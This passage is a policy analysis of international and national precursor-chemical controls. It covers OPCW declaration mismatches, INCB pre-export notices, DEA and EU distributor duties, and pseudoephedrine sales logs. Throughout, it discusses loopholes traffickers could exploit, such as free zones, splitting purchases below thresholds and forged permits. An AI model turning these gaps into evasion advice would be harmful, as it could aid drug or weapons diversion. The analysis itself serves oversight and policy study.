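Customs codes are a related problem because they are often broader than the treaty's lists. Ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine are separate Schedule 3 chemicals, but they share one international customs code, so a government that relies on customs data may declare the wrong one. That mistake is not very worrying, since both chemicals are controlled. A code that covers both controlled and uncontrolled chemicals would make it easier to hide trade in the controlled ones.

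A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates two mismatches, because it appears in the exporter's figures for one year and the importer's for the next. Once a government reports this, the OPCW deducts the quantity from both years. Officials should be more concerned if the shipment never appears in the second year, but they cannot know that until the next declarations arrive, more than a year after it left.

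Diversion is easiest to hide in re-exports and free zones, because it may be unclear where the chemical is. In 2008, members agreed on voluntary guidelines that define an import or export as the physical movement of the goods. A country that a cargo only crosses on the way to its intended destination should declare nothing. But some companies report the country that sent the invoice, or the one where the chemical was made, instead of the one that shipped it. Chemicals can also enter and leave a free port without passing through customs, so the government there may not know about them.

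Suppose state A declares 60 tonnes sent to state B, and state B declares nothing. If state C declares 60 tonnes received from state B, a trader has probably moved the cargo through a free zone, which largely explains the discrepancy. If no other state reports the cargo, it may have gone to an honest buyer who failed to report it, to a non-member state that did not have to report it, or to somebody who wants to make weapons. A missing import declaration therefore deserves more attention than a small difference between two declared figures.

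### How many mismatches there are

The OPCW publishes the number of mismatches each year. Since governments declare only yearly totals, a "transfer" in these figures appears to mean a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, which may include many shipments. The counts for 2019 come from the Stimson Center's guide, those for 2021 from OPCW (2023) and those for 2023 from the OPCW's report on 2024. The tonnages come from Vestergaard and colleagues.

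| Year of trade | Tonnes traded | Transfers | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 540,000 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 (71%) | 92 |
| 2021 | 420,000 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 (74%) | 94 |
| 2023 | 579,000 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

The share rose from 66 per cent for 2017 to 74 per cent for 2020, so the Stimson Center was right when it wrote in 2023 that the problem had grown steadily. The share has not kept rising since. Vestergaard and colleagues give 75 per cent for 2023, which they got from the OPCW in January 2025, but the counts in the OPCW's later annual report work out to 70 per cent.

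Their summary also says that three-quarters of declared transfers had discrepancies, but that share applies only to transfers above the threshold, which are about half of the total. As a share of all declared transfers, the 2023 figure is 35 per cent. Governments need not give exact quantities for the smaller transfers, so those may have had discrepancies too.

The annual reports do not give the tonnage of the mismatches, but we can estimate a minimum total. Schedule 2A chemicals are not traded in declarable quantities, so each mismatch should exceed 1 tonne, or 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. The 567 mismatches for 2023 must then total at least 567 tonnes, or 17,000 tonnes if they all involved Schedule 3 chemicals. These are differences between records, not necessarily missing chemicals, and some trades are counted more than once. Even so, a weapons programme could hide its purchases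 in a small fraction of that amount.

The reports also don't include the number of mismatches that governments resolve. Vestergaard and colleagues found that resolving one can take from several months to more than a year, and that many are never resolved. Some national authorities struggle to find the right contact in another country, and some never get a reply.

### Would better records cut the noise?

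When 70 per cent of the larger transfers show a mismatch, a mismatch alone gives officials little reason to suspect diversion. While testing a system for reducing mismatches, Vestergaard and colleagues heard the objection that this was "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". They reply that officials cannot tell which mismatches are suspicious until they have removed the harmless ones. Suppose one of the 567 mismatches for 2023 was a real diversion. An official who picked a case at random would have a 1 in 567 chance of finding it. If better records removed nine-tenths of the harmless cases, the chance would rise to about 1 in 58, and it would be much more practical to investigate each remaining case thoroughly.

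The Schedule 1 figures support this reply. Both governments had to report each transfer separately and in advance, and their declarations matched for 28 of 29 transfers. Schedule 1 trade is tiny and closely supervised, so Schedule 3 declarations would never match as well. But the difference suggests that much of the mismatch in Schedule 3 declarations comes from comparing yearly totals, which combine many companies' mistakes and don't show which shipment caused the gap.

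Customs data would help because they give officials a source besides the companies' own reports. In some countries the customs service is itself the national authority and can check a company's figures directly. Other authorities told the Stimson researchers that customs was a "black box" to which they had no access. Access would reveal exporters that had failed to report, like the two small companies in state A. Customs data would be less useful for trade inside a customs union such as the European Union, where goods cross borders without customs declarations, or for chemicals that share a customs code. Authorities that rely on export permits have another problem, since a company may cancel a shipment after receiving its permit without telling anyone.

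In MATCH, the system that the Stimson researchers tested, the exporting and importing companies enter each deal in a shared digital ledger, which flags any difference between their entries before either government adds up its totals. A company can add a correction but cannot erase the original entry. Twelve national authorities and the OPCW were among those that tried the second version, but they used invented countries and companies, so the trial showed that officials could use the software, not how many real mismatches it would prevent. Some officials worried about its cost, the security of trade secrets, and "verification creep", meaning that governments or the OPCW might see individual deals that the treaty does not require companies to disclose.

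On balance, the objection holds for the present system, but that system could be improved. Officials could already make better use of the mismatches by starting with blanks, free zones and chemicals that a country does not normally trade. Common reporting rules and access to customs data would further reduce the number of mismatches they need to investigate.

Comparing declarations would reveal only some kinds of diversion, even if the records were perfect. Vestergaard and colleagues say that MATCH is not meant to catch deliberate smuggling, and they cite no case in which a mismatch exposed a diversion. There would be no mismatch if a smuggler avoided both countries' records, or if a front company imported thiodiglycol openly, reported every kilogram and then gave it to a weapons maker in the same country.

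## Notifying the importing country before a shipment leaves

The OPCW may not find a mismatch between two countries' trade figures until more than a year after the chemicals are gone. A pre-export notification under the 1988 drug convention lets the importing country's officials object before the chemicals leave the exporter's warehouse.

### Which notices are compulsory

Article 12 covers two tables of chemicals. Table I contains most of the chemicals that become part of a drug, such as ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are both starting materials for methamphetamine. Table II consists mainly of solvents and acids that industry uses in very large quantities, such as acetone, toluene and hydrochloric acid. Governments must monitor international trade in the chemicals in both tables and work with manufacturers and traders, who have to report suspicious orders.

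The duty to send notices under paragraph 10(a) is narrower, because it covers Table I chemicals and applies only if the importing country has asked for notices. After a government makes one formal request, other members must notify it before each export. The notice names the companies and gives the chemical, quantity, expected dispatch date and point of entry. Governments can also ask for notices about Table II chemicals, and the INCB reminds exporting countries that they must honour any official request.

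By November 2024, 122 governments had asked to be notified before a shipment leaves, including Morocco, Somalia and Viet Nam, which asked that year. More than 40 countries in Africa and Oceania had not. An exporting country may notify them anyway, but the treaty doesn't require it to. A trafficker who needs a false destination for a shipment therefore has a reason to pick one of these countries.

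### From application to reply

In May 2024 an Indian exporter planned to send 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine powder to Kenya. Such an exporter first applies to its own government for permission. The Indian authorities then entered the planned shipment in PEN Online, the INCB's website for exchanging notices, which only national authorities can use. The INCB says the website launched in March 2006, although UNODC says 2005.

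The importing country's officials now have to check the buyer. They can see whether the company holds a licence to handle the chemical, whether they issued its import permit and whether the quantity is plausible. For ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other stimulant precursors, both governments can also consult the importing country's **annual legitimate requirement**, its own estimate of how much it needs to import for lawful uses. By November 2024, 185 governments had given the INCB at least one such estimate. INCB staff also watch the totals and ask a government to explain if the shipments notified to it approach or exceed its estimate.

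Kenya's check was simple, because nobody had issued the importer a permit. Kenya objected, and the Indian authorities opened an investigation.

If Kenya had found nothing wrong, it could have told India so or not replied. The exporting authority sets a deadline for replies and may release the shipment if it has heard nothing by then. European Union law, for instance, gives the importing country 15 working days, after which the exporting member state may authorise the export if it has received no warning. Waiting for an explicit yes would be safer, but it would hold up medicines and solvents bound for countries whose officials rarely answer.

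In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices. Importing authorities objected to 8 per cent of them (roughly 2,750), up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Most objections concerned administrative problems, and exporting authorities later released most of the affected shipments when they found no evidence of a crime. The number of objections is therefore a poor guide to how many diversions the system prevents. The volume of notices changed little in 2025, when governments used the system to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments (UN News, 2026).

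### The shipment that never reached Libya

In January 2024 French authorities notified Libya of a shipment of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both as raw powder. The INCB identified the shipment as suspicious because the quantities were large, the exporter and importer both appeared to be new to the trade, and other countries had earlier notified suspicious shipments of pseudoephedrine to Libya. Libya also had no lawful need for either chemical in powder form.

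Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected through PEN Online before the French deadline. But the French authorities had already released the shipment, after receiving an email that appeared to come from an official at Libya's health ministry and confirmed that the order was genuine. The chemicals never arrived in Libya, and there is no record of them leaving the European Union. The INCB believes they were diverted within the EU.

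Libya objected through PEN Online by the deadline, as an importing country is supposed to, but France still lost a tonne of precursors because its officials relied on a false confirmation from outside the system. A reply in PEN Online comes from a national authority's account, so it is harder to fake than an email sent in an official's name. The French authorities would have received the objection in time if they had waited for the deadline and accepted only a reply through the system.

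Authorities have also identified suspicious shipments before they left because the import permits were false or irregular. India stopped two shipments to Yemen, together nearly a tonne of pseudoephedrine powder, after an objection that the wrong office had issued the import permits. Such a permit may be forged, but it may also result from confusion about which office is responsible. The INCB notes that some countries have three or more authorities for these chemicals, often with overlapping responsibilities. An exporting government that receives a permit from one of these countries may not know which office to rely on.

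A stolen identity would be harder to detect than a forged permit. If a trafficker orders in the name of a real, licensed medicine company, officials who check the licence will find it valid. To detect the fraud, they would have to call the company on a number they already have and ask whether it placed the order.

### Notices nobody reads

According to slides the INCB presented in July 2025, exporting countries had sent about 500,000 notices since the launch, and importing authorities had viewed 85 per cent of them. That left about 75,000 unopened, and because a lack of reply counts as consent, exporting countries could have released those shipments without any check by the importing country. The 85 per cent is also a generous measure of how many shipments were checked, since an official can open a notice without investigating the buyer. The INCB is most concerned about Africa, where some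 registered authorities do not look at their notices regularly, or at all.

Other countries cannot see the notifications because they have never registered for PEN Online. In November 2024, 169 countries and territories had access to the system, and 145 of them used it almost daily. But exporters planned shipments of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine to 179 countries and territories that year, so at least ten destinations apparently had no access. Thirteen countries had not told the INCB which authority, if any, was responsible for precursor control.

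Pre-export notices also do not cover sales within a common market, because member countries do not treat these as international trade. A French company, for example, can sell to a Polish one without sending a notice. A diverter who obtains a chemical anywhere in such a market can then move it across several of the market's internal borders without any notice appearing in PEN Online.

### After a lawful import

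A notice also cannot show what a genuine importer will do with the chemical later. In 2023 the authorities of Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovakia broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine. A Romanian company had supplied it with tablets containing ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Romania's official estimate of its need for ephedrine powder had risen from 1 tonne in 2021 to more than 8 tonnes in 2022, and it fell to zero after the arrests. The INCB thinks the company's orders may explain the rise. If so, an exporting country that checked the orders against the estimate would have found them acceptable, because the orders themselves had raised the estimate.

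Estimates can also fail when governments neglect them. More than 45 countries and territories have not updated some of their estimates, and some figures are over ten years old. Several governments have given estimates far above anything they import, which leaves room for a large illicit order.

In a case in India, a manufacturer produced 3.96 million capsules for South Sudan, each supposed to contain 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine. Chemists tested samples and found none. The authorities accuse the company's director of diverting the 475 kilograms that should have gone into the capsules. No notice would have exposed this, because the alleged diversion took place inside a licensed factory and the treaty exempts finished medicines. An exporter who did send a notice would have described the capsules as their labels did.

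Domestic diversion is also common with potassium permanganate, a Table I chemical that cocaine makers use. Most of what governments seize comes from within their own countries.

### Chemicals that need no notice

PEN Online Light, the INCB's voluntary channel for unlisted chemicals, works much like PEN Online. Governments can also give access to agencies that have no role under Article 12 but enforce national rules on these chemicals.

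| | PEN Online | PEN Online Light |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Tables I and II | Unlisted chemicals |
| Sending a notice | Compulsory if the importing country has asked | Voluntary |
| Exporting governments that sent notices | 65 | 15 |
| Notices | About 34,400 in the year to November 2024 | Almost 1,700 from October 2022 to November 2024 |
| Share that drew an objection | 8% | 13% |

The voluntary system handled about one notice for every 40 in the compulsory one. Most objections concerned caustic soda, acetic acid and GBL, an industrial solvent. Exporters also sent the most notices for these chemicals, so the higher rate of objections may come from a few wary importing countries. Still, it suggests that some governments want to refuse chemicals that the treaty does not cover.

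China has gone further for a few destinations. In May 2024 it began requiring a letter of non-objection for exports to certain countries of 24 more chemicals, all outside the treaty's tables. At China's request, the INCB added them to PEN Online Light so that China could notify the importing governments. In November 2025 China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico, and it has since added five more, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Exports of 41 chemicals to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan also need permits. Exporters need no such permits for other destinations, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). A trader would therefore avoid the permit rule by shipping one of these chemicals to another country first,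 unless officials there notice and stop the onward shipment. A voluntary notice to that country could give its officials the chance to do so.

The INCB's Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), a platform for sharing news of incidents, opened in 2012. By November 2024 it had more than 700 active users in 325 agencies, and they had reported over 4,800 incidents. An officer who seizes a drum can record the chemical, the companies involved and how the traffickers moved it, and an officer elsewhere may recognise a name from another case. PICS therefore supplies some of the information that a pre-export notice lacks. For example, it may show that a buyer with a valid permit has already been linked to a seizure in another country.

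The counts in PICS depend heavily on who reports. Incidents involving equipment rose from 14 to 130 in a year, mainly because US customs officers entered 109 seizures of pill presses and similar machines. The locations of incidents are more informative than the counts. Of the about 500 incidents in the year to November 2024, more than 230 occurred at airports or at mail and parcel facilities. Officials who watch only declared bulk cargo would miss many of these incidents.

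### Whether diversion has fallen

The INCB considers PEN Online very effective at reducing the diversion of precursors from lawful international trade. Part of its evidence is that P-2-P and phenylacetic acid, two stimulant precursors with lawful uses, are now rarely diverted from legitimate trade, and that the supplies police seize were often made illegally. World seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine also fell between 2012 and 2022. China accounted for more than two-thirds of the ephedrine seized in the decade to 2022, and most of the ephedrine seized there was probably made illegally too.

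The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) describes diversion of lawfully made controlled drugs, such as morphine, as "very low". Governments monitor those drugs under two older treaties, so this claim should not count as evidence here.

Seizures may also have fallen because police looked less hard or traffickers got better at hiding shipments. Methamphetamine seizures stayed high while ephedrine seizures fell, so drug makers evidently found their ingredients somewhere. The INCB says that a switch to designer precursors explains only part of the difference. Records of the shipments stopped through the notices are also incomplete. For 2023, only nine governments reported stopping shipments, mostly for administrative reasons, and the INCB knows of suspicious cases that governments did not report.

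In 2023, seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine jumped to more than 15 tonnes, more than in the previous two years combined. This does not necessarily mean the notices were failing, because about three-quarters of the total was seized in Pakistan, Romania and the Netherlands, where the known sources were mostly ones the notices could not cover. Pakistan seized 5 tonnes, all reportedly from Afghanistan. The 2 tonnes seized in the Netherlands also came from Afghanistan, in bags labelled as talcum powder, and laboratory analysis showed that it was made from the ephedra plant. Romania's 4.3 tonnes may be connected to the tablet company.

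Most likely, notices have made it harder to divert listed chemicals from legal international trade, and many traffickers have turned instead to smuggling, domestic suppliers and unlisted ingredients. The added difficulty is a real gain, though nobody has measured its size, and the remaining risk is considerable. Exporters gave notice of plans to ship almost 1,700 tonnes of pseudoephedrine and 102 tonnes of ephedrine in the year to November 2024. If traffickers diverted 1 per cent of that, they would have about 18 tonnes, more than twice what Pakistan and the Netherlands together seized in 2023.

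## What chemical distributors must check and report

Officials who read a pre-export notification usually know the buyer only from paperwork. The company selling the chemical takes the order, receives the payment and arranges the delivery, so it has a better chance of noticing something wrong. The United States and the European Union therefore require distributors to check their customers and report suspicious orders. But a distributor loses money on every sale it refuses, which gives it a reason not to check carefully.

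### Who has to register

US law sorts drug precursors and related chemicals into two lists. In July 2026, List I had 42 entries and List II had 11, according to *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The lists resemble the two tables of the 1988 convention, with the main precursors, such as ephedrine and methylamine, on List I and mostly solvents and acids on List II. They do not match exactly, since potassium permanganate, for example, is in Table I but on List II.

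Under eCFR's *Persons required to register*, companies that make, import, distribute or export List I chemicals must register with the DEA every year for the specific chemicals they handle, with some exemptions. Sellers of List II chemicals do not have to register, but they must keep records and report suspicious orders.

A distributor selling a List I chemical must check that its customer is registered or exempt, but this check doesn't establish that the customer is honest. DEA's *Knowing Your Customer/Suspicious Orders Reporting* explains that a registration means the company applied properly and had the required records and security systems when the DEA inspected it. It is not evidence of how the company has behaved since.

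### Adding up a month's orders

Most of a distributor's duties apply only to a "regulated transaction", which for many chemicals means a sale that reaches a threshold. The thresholds range from 1 gram for propionic anhydride to 1,023 kilograms for acetic anhydride. Twenty-two List I chemicals, including ephedrine, iodine and several fentanyl precursors, have no threshold, so the duties apply to sales of any size.

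Where a chemical has a threshold, distributors must add up a customer's purchases over a calendar month under section 1310.04 of the regulations. For example, if a water-treatment company buys potassium permanganate from an American distributor, all its purchases that month count toward the 55-kilogram threshold for domestic sales.

| Order | Quantity | Total for March | Regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
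| 4 March | 20 kg | 20 kg | No |
| 15 March | 20 kg | 40 kg | No |
| 26 March | 18 kg | 58 kg | Yes |

No single order comes near the 55-kilogram threshold, but the third takes the month's total past it. The distributor must then identify the buyer, record the sale and report it if anything about it is suspicious. The distributor can tell that the third order crossed the threshold only if it kept track of the first two, even though neither was regulated when it was placed.

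If the third order had arrived on 2 April, the count would have restarted at 18 kilograms and none of the three sales would have been regulated. Under a rolling 30-day total, like the one that limits a shopper's purchases of pseudoephedrine, the third sale would still have been regulated.

DEA's *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions* explains that an exporter counts its shipments of one chemical to one customer toward the threshold, while an importer counts everything it receives of one chemical from all its suppliers. If an exporter's third small shipment to a customer unknown to the DEA will take the total across the threshold, the exporter must give the agency 15 days' notice before sending it. A distributor with several branches must have a system for detecting customers who buy from more than one branch.

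But a distributor cannot add up sales it does not know about. If the water-treatment company bought 20 kilograms from each of three unrelated distributors, none would see a total above 20 kilograms. The monthly total also does not apply to domestic sales of acetone, toluene and one other common solvent, for which each sale is counted separately.

Criminal law covers part of this gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts A* (2020), anyone who splits a reportable amount into small units to avoid records or reports can go to prison for up to ten years. But a prosecutor has to prove that intent, and many honest customers place small orders because they have little storage space.

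### Checking the buyer

The know-your-customer duty starts when the customer places an order. A business must show documents that prove its identity, and the distributor must confirm that the business exists. The regulations suggest checking the telephone directory or asking the local chamber of commerce, and DEA's *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023) adds business licences, online searches, social media and a check of the location. An individual, or anyone paying cash, must provide a signature, a driving licence and a second form of identification. For a new business customer, the distributor also keeps a list of the people authorised to buy and ships only when one of them places the order.

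The standard is lower for exports. An exporter must make a "good faith inquiry", which can mean finding the foreign company in a trade directory, asking an embassy or accepting official documents that the buyer supplies. The last method is the least reliable, because a dishonest buyer can supply forged ones. Exporters must treat any sale to an individual or for cash as suspect.

The record of a sale must include both parties' names and addresses, the date, the chemical, the quantity, the method of delivery and the identification the buyer used. The distributor keeps it for two years. Ordinary business records are enough if staff can retrieve them easily.

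### What makes an order suspicious

A distributor must report extraordinary quantities, uncommon methods of payment or delivery, and anything else that it believes may point to illegal use. The regulations do not define "extraordinary", so the distributor has to judge what is normal for its trade.

In the late 1990s, a task force of officials and chemical companies wrote voluntary guidelines that give distributors some help. The warning signs in them resemble those that BIS gives to sellers of AI chips. Examples include a customer who repeatedly buys the maximum amount as often as the seller allows, and one who wants to pay cash or refuses to open a credit account. Other signs are delivery to a home address or post office box and a freight forwarder named as the final recipient. The distributor should also ask whether the chemical suits the buyer's line of business and whether the buyer wants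 only regulated chemicals.

The DEA stresses that no one sign is enough. A customer who has trouble pronouncing a chemical's name may just be new to the job. If the same customer also wants to pay cash, won't say what the chemical is for and asks for delivery to a house, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

For distributors with too many orders to read individually, the guidelines include a formula for medicines that contain a List I chemical. The distributor adds up all purchases of these products by one type of customer over 12 months, then divides by customer-months, the number of months in which each customer bought any, summed across customers. It multiplies this average by 8 for ordinary over-the-counter products, or by 3 for certain controlled drugs, to get each customer's monthly limit. For example, if 50 pharmacies each buy cold tablets every month and together buy 6,000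 boxes in a year, the average is 10 boxes over 600 customer-months, so the limit for each pharmacy is 80 boxes a month. The distributor reports a pharmacy that exceeds the limit in two consecutive months, or in any three months out of six.

The formula is easy to apply, but it misses a lot. A pharmacy whose orders jumped from 2 boxes a month to 79 would stay under the limit, although a clerk who knew the shop would probably notice. Large diverted orders also raise the average, which raises everyone's limit. The report goes out at the end of the month, after at least two months of heavy buying, so most of the tablets will already have left the warehouse.

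The law requires the distributor to report to the local DEA office as early as it can, preferably before completing the sale, and to follow up in writing within 15 days. DEA's *Reporting Regulated Transactions Involving Listed Chemicals*, an August 2023 letter to the industry, introduced an online form and reminded companies that this duty applies whether or not they are registered.

After reporting an order, a distributor can ship it without the DEA's approval unless the agency has already warned it about that buyer. But supplying a List I chemical with reasonable cause to believe that the customer will use it to make drugs is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A distributor with strong suspicions would therefore be unwise to report the order and ship it anyway.

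### What a missed report costs

Under the U.S. Code, a distributor that negligently fails to make a report faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and one that sells without identifying the buyer faces up to $25,000, before any adjustment for inflation. If the violation was deliberate, the penalty can be a year in prison, a criminal fine or both. Congress has been much tougher on opioids, for which a registered manufacturer or distributor can face a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for failures related to reporting suspicious orders.

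Taminco, a chemical manufacturer in Pennsylvania, paid far more than these amounts because its violations covered many large shipments. The charges in *United States of America v. Taminco US, Inc* (2015) describe about 47 shipments of methylamine solution to Mexico between October 2007 and June 2010, each weighing around 16,800 kilograms. The threshold for methylamine is 1 kilogram. Taminco sold the chemical through an agent in Mexico, who provided the customers' names and addresses. Taminco never verified that the customers existed.

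In March 2010 Mexican authorities blocked five loads meant for one of these customers. Two months later, an associate of the agent collected three of them from a freight forwarder on the American side of the border. Taminco did not find out where the three loads had gone or tell the DEA they were missing, and in June it resumed shipments to the same customer. In August 2011 DEA agents found wrappers from Taminco drums in a building in Arizona. Over the next eight months, officers seized 11 drums from the missing loads, which would normally have held a total of 288 drums.

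Taminco pleaded guilty to six counts. It paid a $650,000 fine, forfeited $210,374 and paid another $475,000 in a civil settlement, according to *Allentown Company Sentenced For Violating Procedures Related To Chemical Shipments*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The total, about $1.34 million, was more than six times what Taminco received for the six loads in the criminal charges. But if all 47 shipments sold at similar prices, they brought in about $1.65 million, so the penalties were less than the company's revenue from these customers but probably more than its profit.

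Taminco's offences were failing to identify customers and failing to report missing chemicals. It was not convicted of overlooking a suspicious order, which is likely harder to prove. A prosecutor can show that a company has no evidence that it checked a customer, but whether the seller had a duty to report an odd circumstance depends partly on what it believed at the time.

Enforcement is also infrequent. Houck (2025), in *Companies Shipping Chemicals*, writes that civil settlements over listed chemicals other than pseudoephedrine are rare, with only ten since 2000 involving companies not registered with the DEA. In one, the shipping company IMC Pro agreed to pay $400,000 after the DEA seized packages in Texas containing 26.4 kilograms of the fentanyl precursor 1-boc-4-piperidone and a larger amount of another chemical. IMC Pro had let companies operating in China use its accounts with American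 carriers to print shipping labels. It did not handle the packages or keep records of their contents, and it closed the accounts when it learned what was in them. A registered distributor, Shrieve Chemical, agreed to pay $300,000 over alleged violations that included record-keeping failures, according to the DEA's *Chemical Importer to Pay $300,000 in Civil Penalties for Alleged Violations* (2024).

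### The European Union's signed declarations

The EU has two regulations on drug precursors, one from 2004 for trade between its members and one from 2005 for trade with other countries. Both divide chemicals into categories by risk. A company needs a licence to trade in the most sensitive chemicals, such as ephedrine, and a registration for a second group that includes acetic anhydride. It must also name an officer responsible for the trade, so the authorities know whom to question. European distributors, like American ones, must report unusual orders.

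The main difference is the EU's **customer declaration**, a statement of intended use that the customer signs before buying a chemical in either of these groups from an EU seller. A regular buyer of a second-group chemical can sign one declaration to cover a year's orders. American distributors also have to consider a buyer's purpose, but the EU's written declaration gives investigators a specific claim to check. The EU also exempts small purchases of second-group chemicals based on a customer's yearly total, so a buyer cannot stay exempt by spreading a large purchase over several months.

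A signature does not prove that the statement is true, and a seller can file the form without thinking about it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace both laws. The proposal also covers designer precursors and includes digital customer verification. An electronic check against official records could expose a forged or expired licence much faster than a paper form could. But it would not have stopped the Romanian tablet company that supplied methamphetamine makers, if that company's paperwork was genuine.

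The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) estimates the cost of digital verification separately from the costs of licences, annual reports and other customer checks. It uses the "standard cost model", which broadly multiplies the time a task takes by the cost of that time and by how often companies must do it. If a check took 15 minutes of an employee's time at €40 an hour, 100,000 checks would cost €1 million. The Commission compares costs and benefits over three years and spreads one-off expenses, such as new software, across that period.

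The benefits are much harder to estimate. The Commission estimated that the measures could reduce the precursors available to drug makers by 60 per cent. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, asked for the assumptions behind that figure. The board also questioned whether the Commission could judge the measures' proportionality when their effect on crime and health was so unclear. The staff then explained their method and its limitations more fully. The 60 per cent is best read as an assumption about how well the rules might work, since nobody has yet tried them.

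The Council of the EU received the proposal on 4 December 2025. It becomes law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text. Until a new regulation applies, companies must follow the 2004 and 2005 rules.

### Sellers with a reason not to ask

All these rules rely on companies to question orders they profit from. A Taminco load sold for about $35,000, more than three times the basic civil penalty for negligently missing one report. A distributor that cared only about money and expected the DEA to notice few of its mistakes might risk asking fewer questions. The threat of prison should deter a seller who knows what the customer is doing, but it has less effect on one who has avoided finding out.

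Online marketplaces have a similar incentive, and it is less clear that precursor rules apply to them. Latham (2026), in *The Storefront Loophole*, a November commentary for the research nonprofit C4ADS, found that three business-to-business marketplaces registered in the United States carried advertisements from nine restricted Chinese entities. The US Treasury had sanctioned five of them in 2023, American prosecutors had indicted two, and the DEA had seized the web domains of the other two. The products advertised included 1-boc-4-piperidone. A company that has lost its website can still give customers its phone number and email address through such a listing.

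Latham argues that the sanctioned companies' listings are a failure of enforcement, because US law already bans dealing with these companies and hosting their advertisements may break that law. No similar ban applies to the other four, so a marketplace has no clear duty to remove their listings. The DEA's reporting duty covers companies that make, distribute, import or export listed chemicals, and brokers of international deals, so it may not cover a website that only displays advertisements. The findings do not show how much the nine entities sold through the listings, or whether the marketplaces knew who they were. But names on a public sanctions list are among the easiest warning signs to check, and these advertisements were still online three years after the sanctions.

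A seller who does ask for proof can still be deceived. In a case in Gujarat, India, two people are accused of forging end-user certificates to obtain chemicals for making fentanyl, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The chemicals went to a company in Guatemala with links to a Mexican cartel. A supplier can check for forgery by phoning the supposed end user on a number it finds independently, but that takes time, and a supplier with a certificate on file has little commercial reason to do more.

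### Burden and false alarms

Distributors can fairly reply that nearly all their customers are honest. Suppose a distributor fills 10,000 orders a year and five of them are for illegal drug makers. Even if its checks catch all five and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the rest, it will report about 105 orders, of which about 100 are innocent. Each false alarm takes staff time, may delay a delivery and could offend a good customer. The DEA accepts part of this point, since it says in its guidelines that a purchase with several warning signs may still have a legitimate explanation.

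It is less clear how heavy companies find the burden. The Commission's researchers interviewed 50 businesses and trade bodies and received 81 valid responses to a survey of companies, 43 of them from small and medium-sized firms. Another 759 people opened the survey but did not finish it. The Scrutiny Board noted mixed opinions on whether the administrative burden was a problem. Representatives of online marketplaces declined to be interviewed, so the consultation provided little evidence of what customer checks would cost them.

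The objection is strongest against rules that make a company report every unusual quantity, because orders vary for many ordinary reasons. It is much weaker against basic identity checks, which a company can do once for a new customer and update from time to time. Taminco could have avoided prosecution by checking that its customers existed and calling the DEA when three truckloads of a methamphetamine precursor went missing, neither of which required a sophisticated model of suspicious behaviour.

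## Logging pseudoephedrine sales at the pharmacy counter

A chemical distributor can telephone a new business customer to ask what an order is for, but a pharmacist selling cold tablets to a stranger has no comparable check. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act therefore limits how much each person may buy and makes the shop keep a record, whatever the buyer's purpose.

### Limits on the seller and the buyer

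According to DEA's *CMEA General Information* (2006), the act limits sellers to 3.6 grams per customer per day, but its limit of 9 grams in 30 days applies only to buyers. An ordinary pharmacy therefore has no 30-day sales limit, though mail-order firms and temporary stalls may sell a customer no more than 7.5 grams in that period.

Two pharmacies could therefore each sell the same person 3.6 grams on the same day without anyone breaking federal law. If a third pharmacy did the same, the buyer would exceed the 9-gram limit, but all three pharmacies would have complied.

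Both limits apply to the weight of pseudoephedrine itself, not of the salt in the tablet. A tablet labelled 60 milligrams usually contains about 49 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, so the daily limit is 73 tablets and the 30-day limit is 183. At four tablets a day, the usual maximum dose, 183 tablets would last one adult about six weeks. A parent buying for a family with hay fever could reach the 30-day limit much sooner.

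Staff must refuse the sale if the name in the log doesn't match the customer's identification. eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* also requires the shop to display a warning that a false entry can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison.

### Why paper logs could not enforce the limit

According to DEA testimony reported by Drug Store News, 76,040 retailers, including 44,993 pharmacies, were certified to sell pseudoephedrine products while Congress was considering a law on electronic logs. Each shop normally kept its own log, so a clerk could check only that log to see whether a customer had already bought 9 grams.

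Checking a customer's past purchases in a paper log was slow. The DEA insisted that paper logs be bound so that nobody could quietly remove a page. One drugstore chain objected that it kept loose pages in alphabetical order because its state required staff to look up each customer's purchases over the past 30 days. A bound book lists sales in the order they happen, so a clerk would have to read through a month of entries for each customer.

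Retailers also argued that federal law did not require them to look. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2020), the DEA replied that the wording they cited came from the act's penalty provisions, which the agency's regulations do not reproduce, but it did not say the retailers were wrong.

Police could add up a person's purchases by copying the logs at each shop, but by then the tablets were gone. In Drug Store News' *Senate judiciary passes anti-'smurfing' legislation* (2008), Senator Chuck Grassley described buying from store to store and city to city as a growing problem, especially near state borders. A month later, U.S. Congress' *Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2008* (2008) made electronic logs easier to use by letting staff enter the customer's details and letting the customer sign a screen or a printed slip. The law still allowed shops to use paper, so the requirement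 to keep electronic logs came from the states.

### One sale in the national log

Most of those states chose the **National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx)**, a shared database that checks each sale before the shop completes it. The Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013) describes how such systems work.

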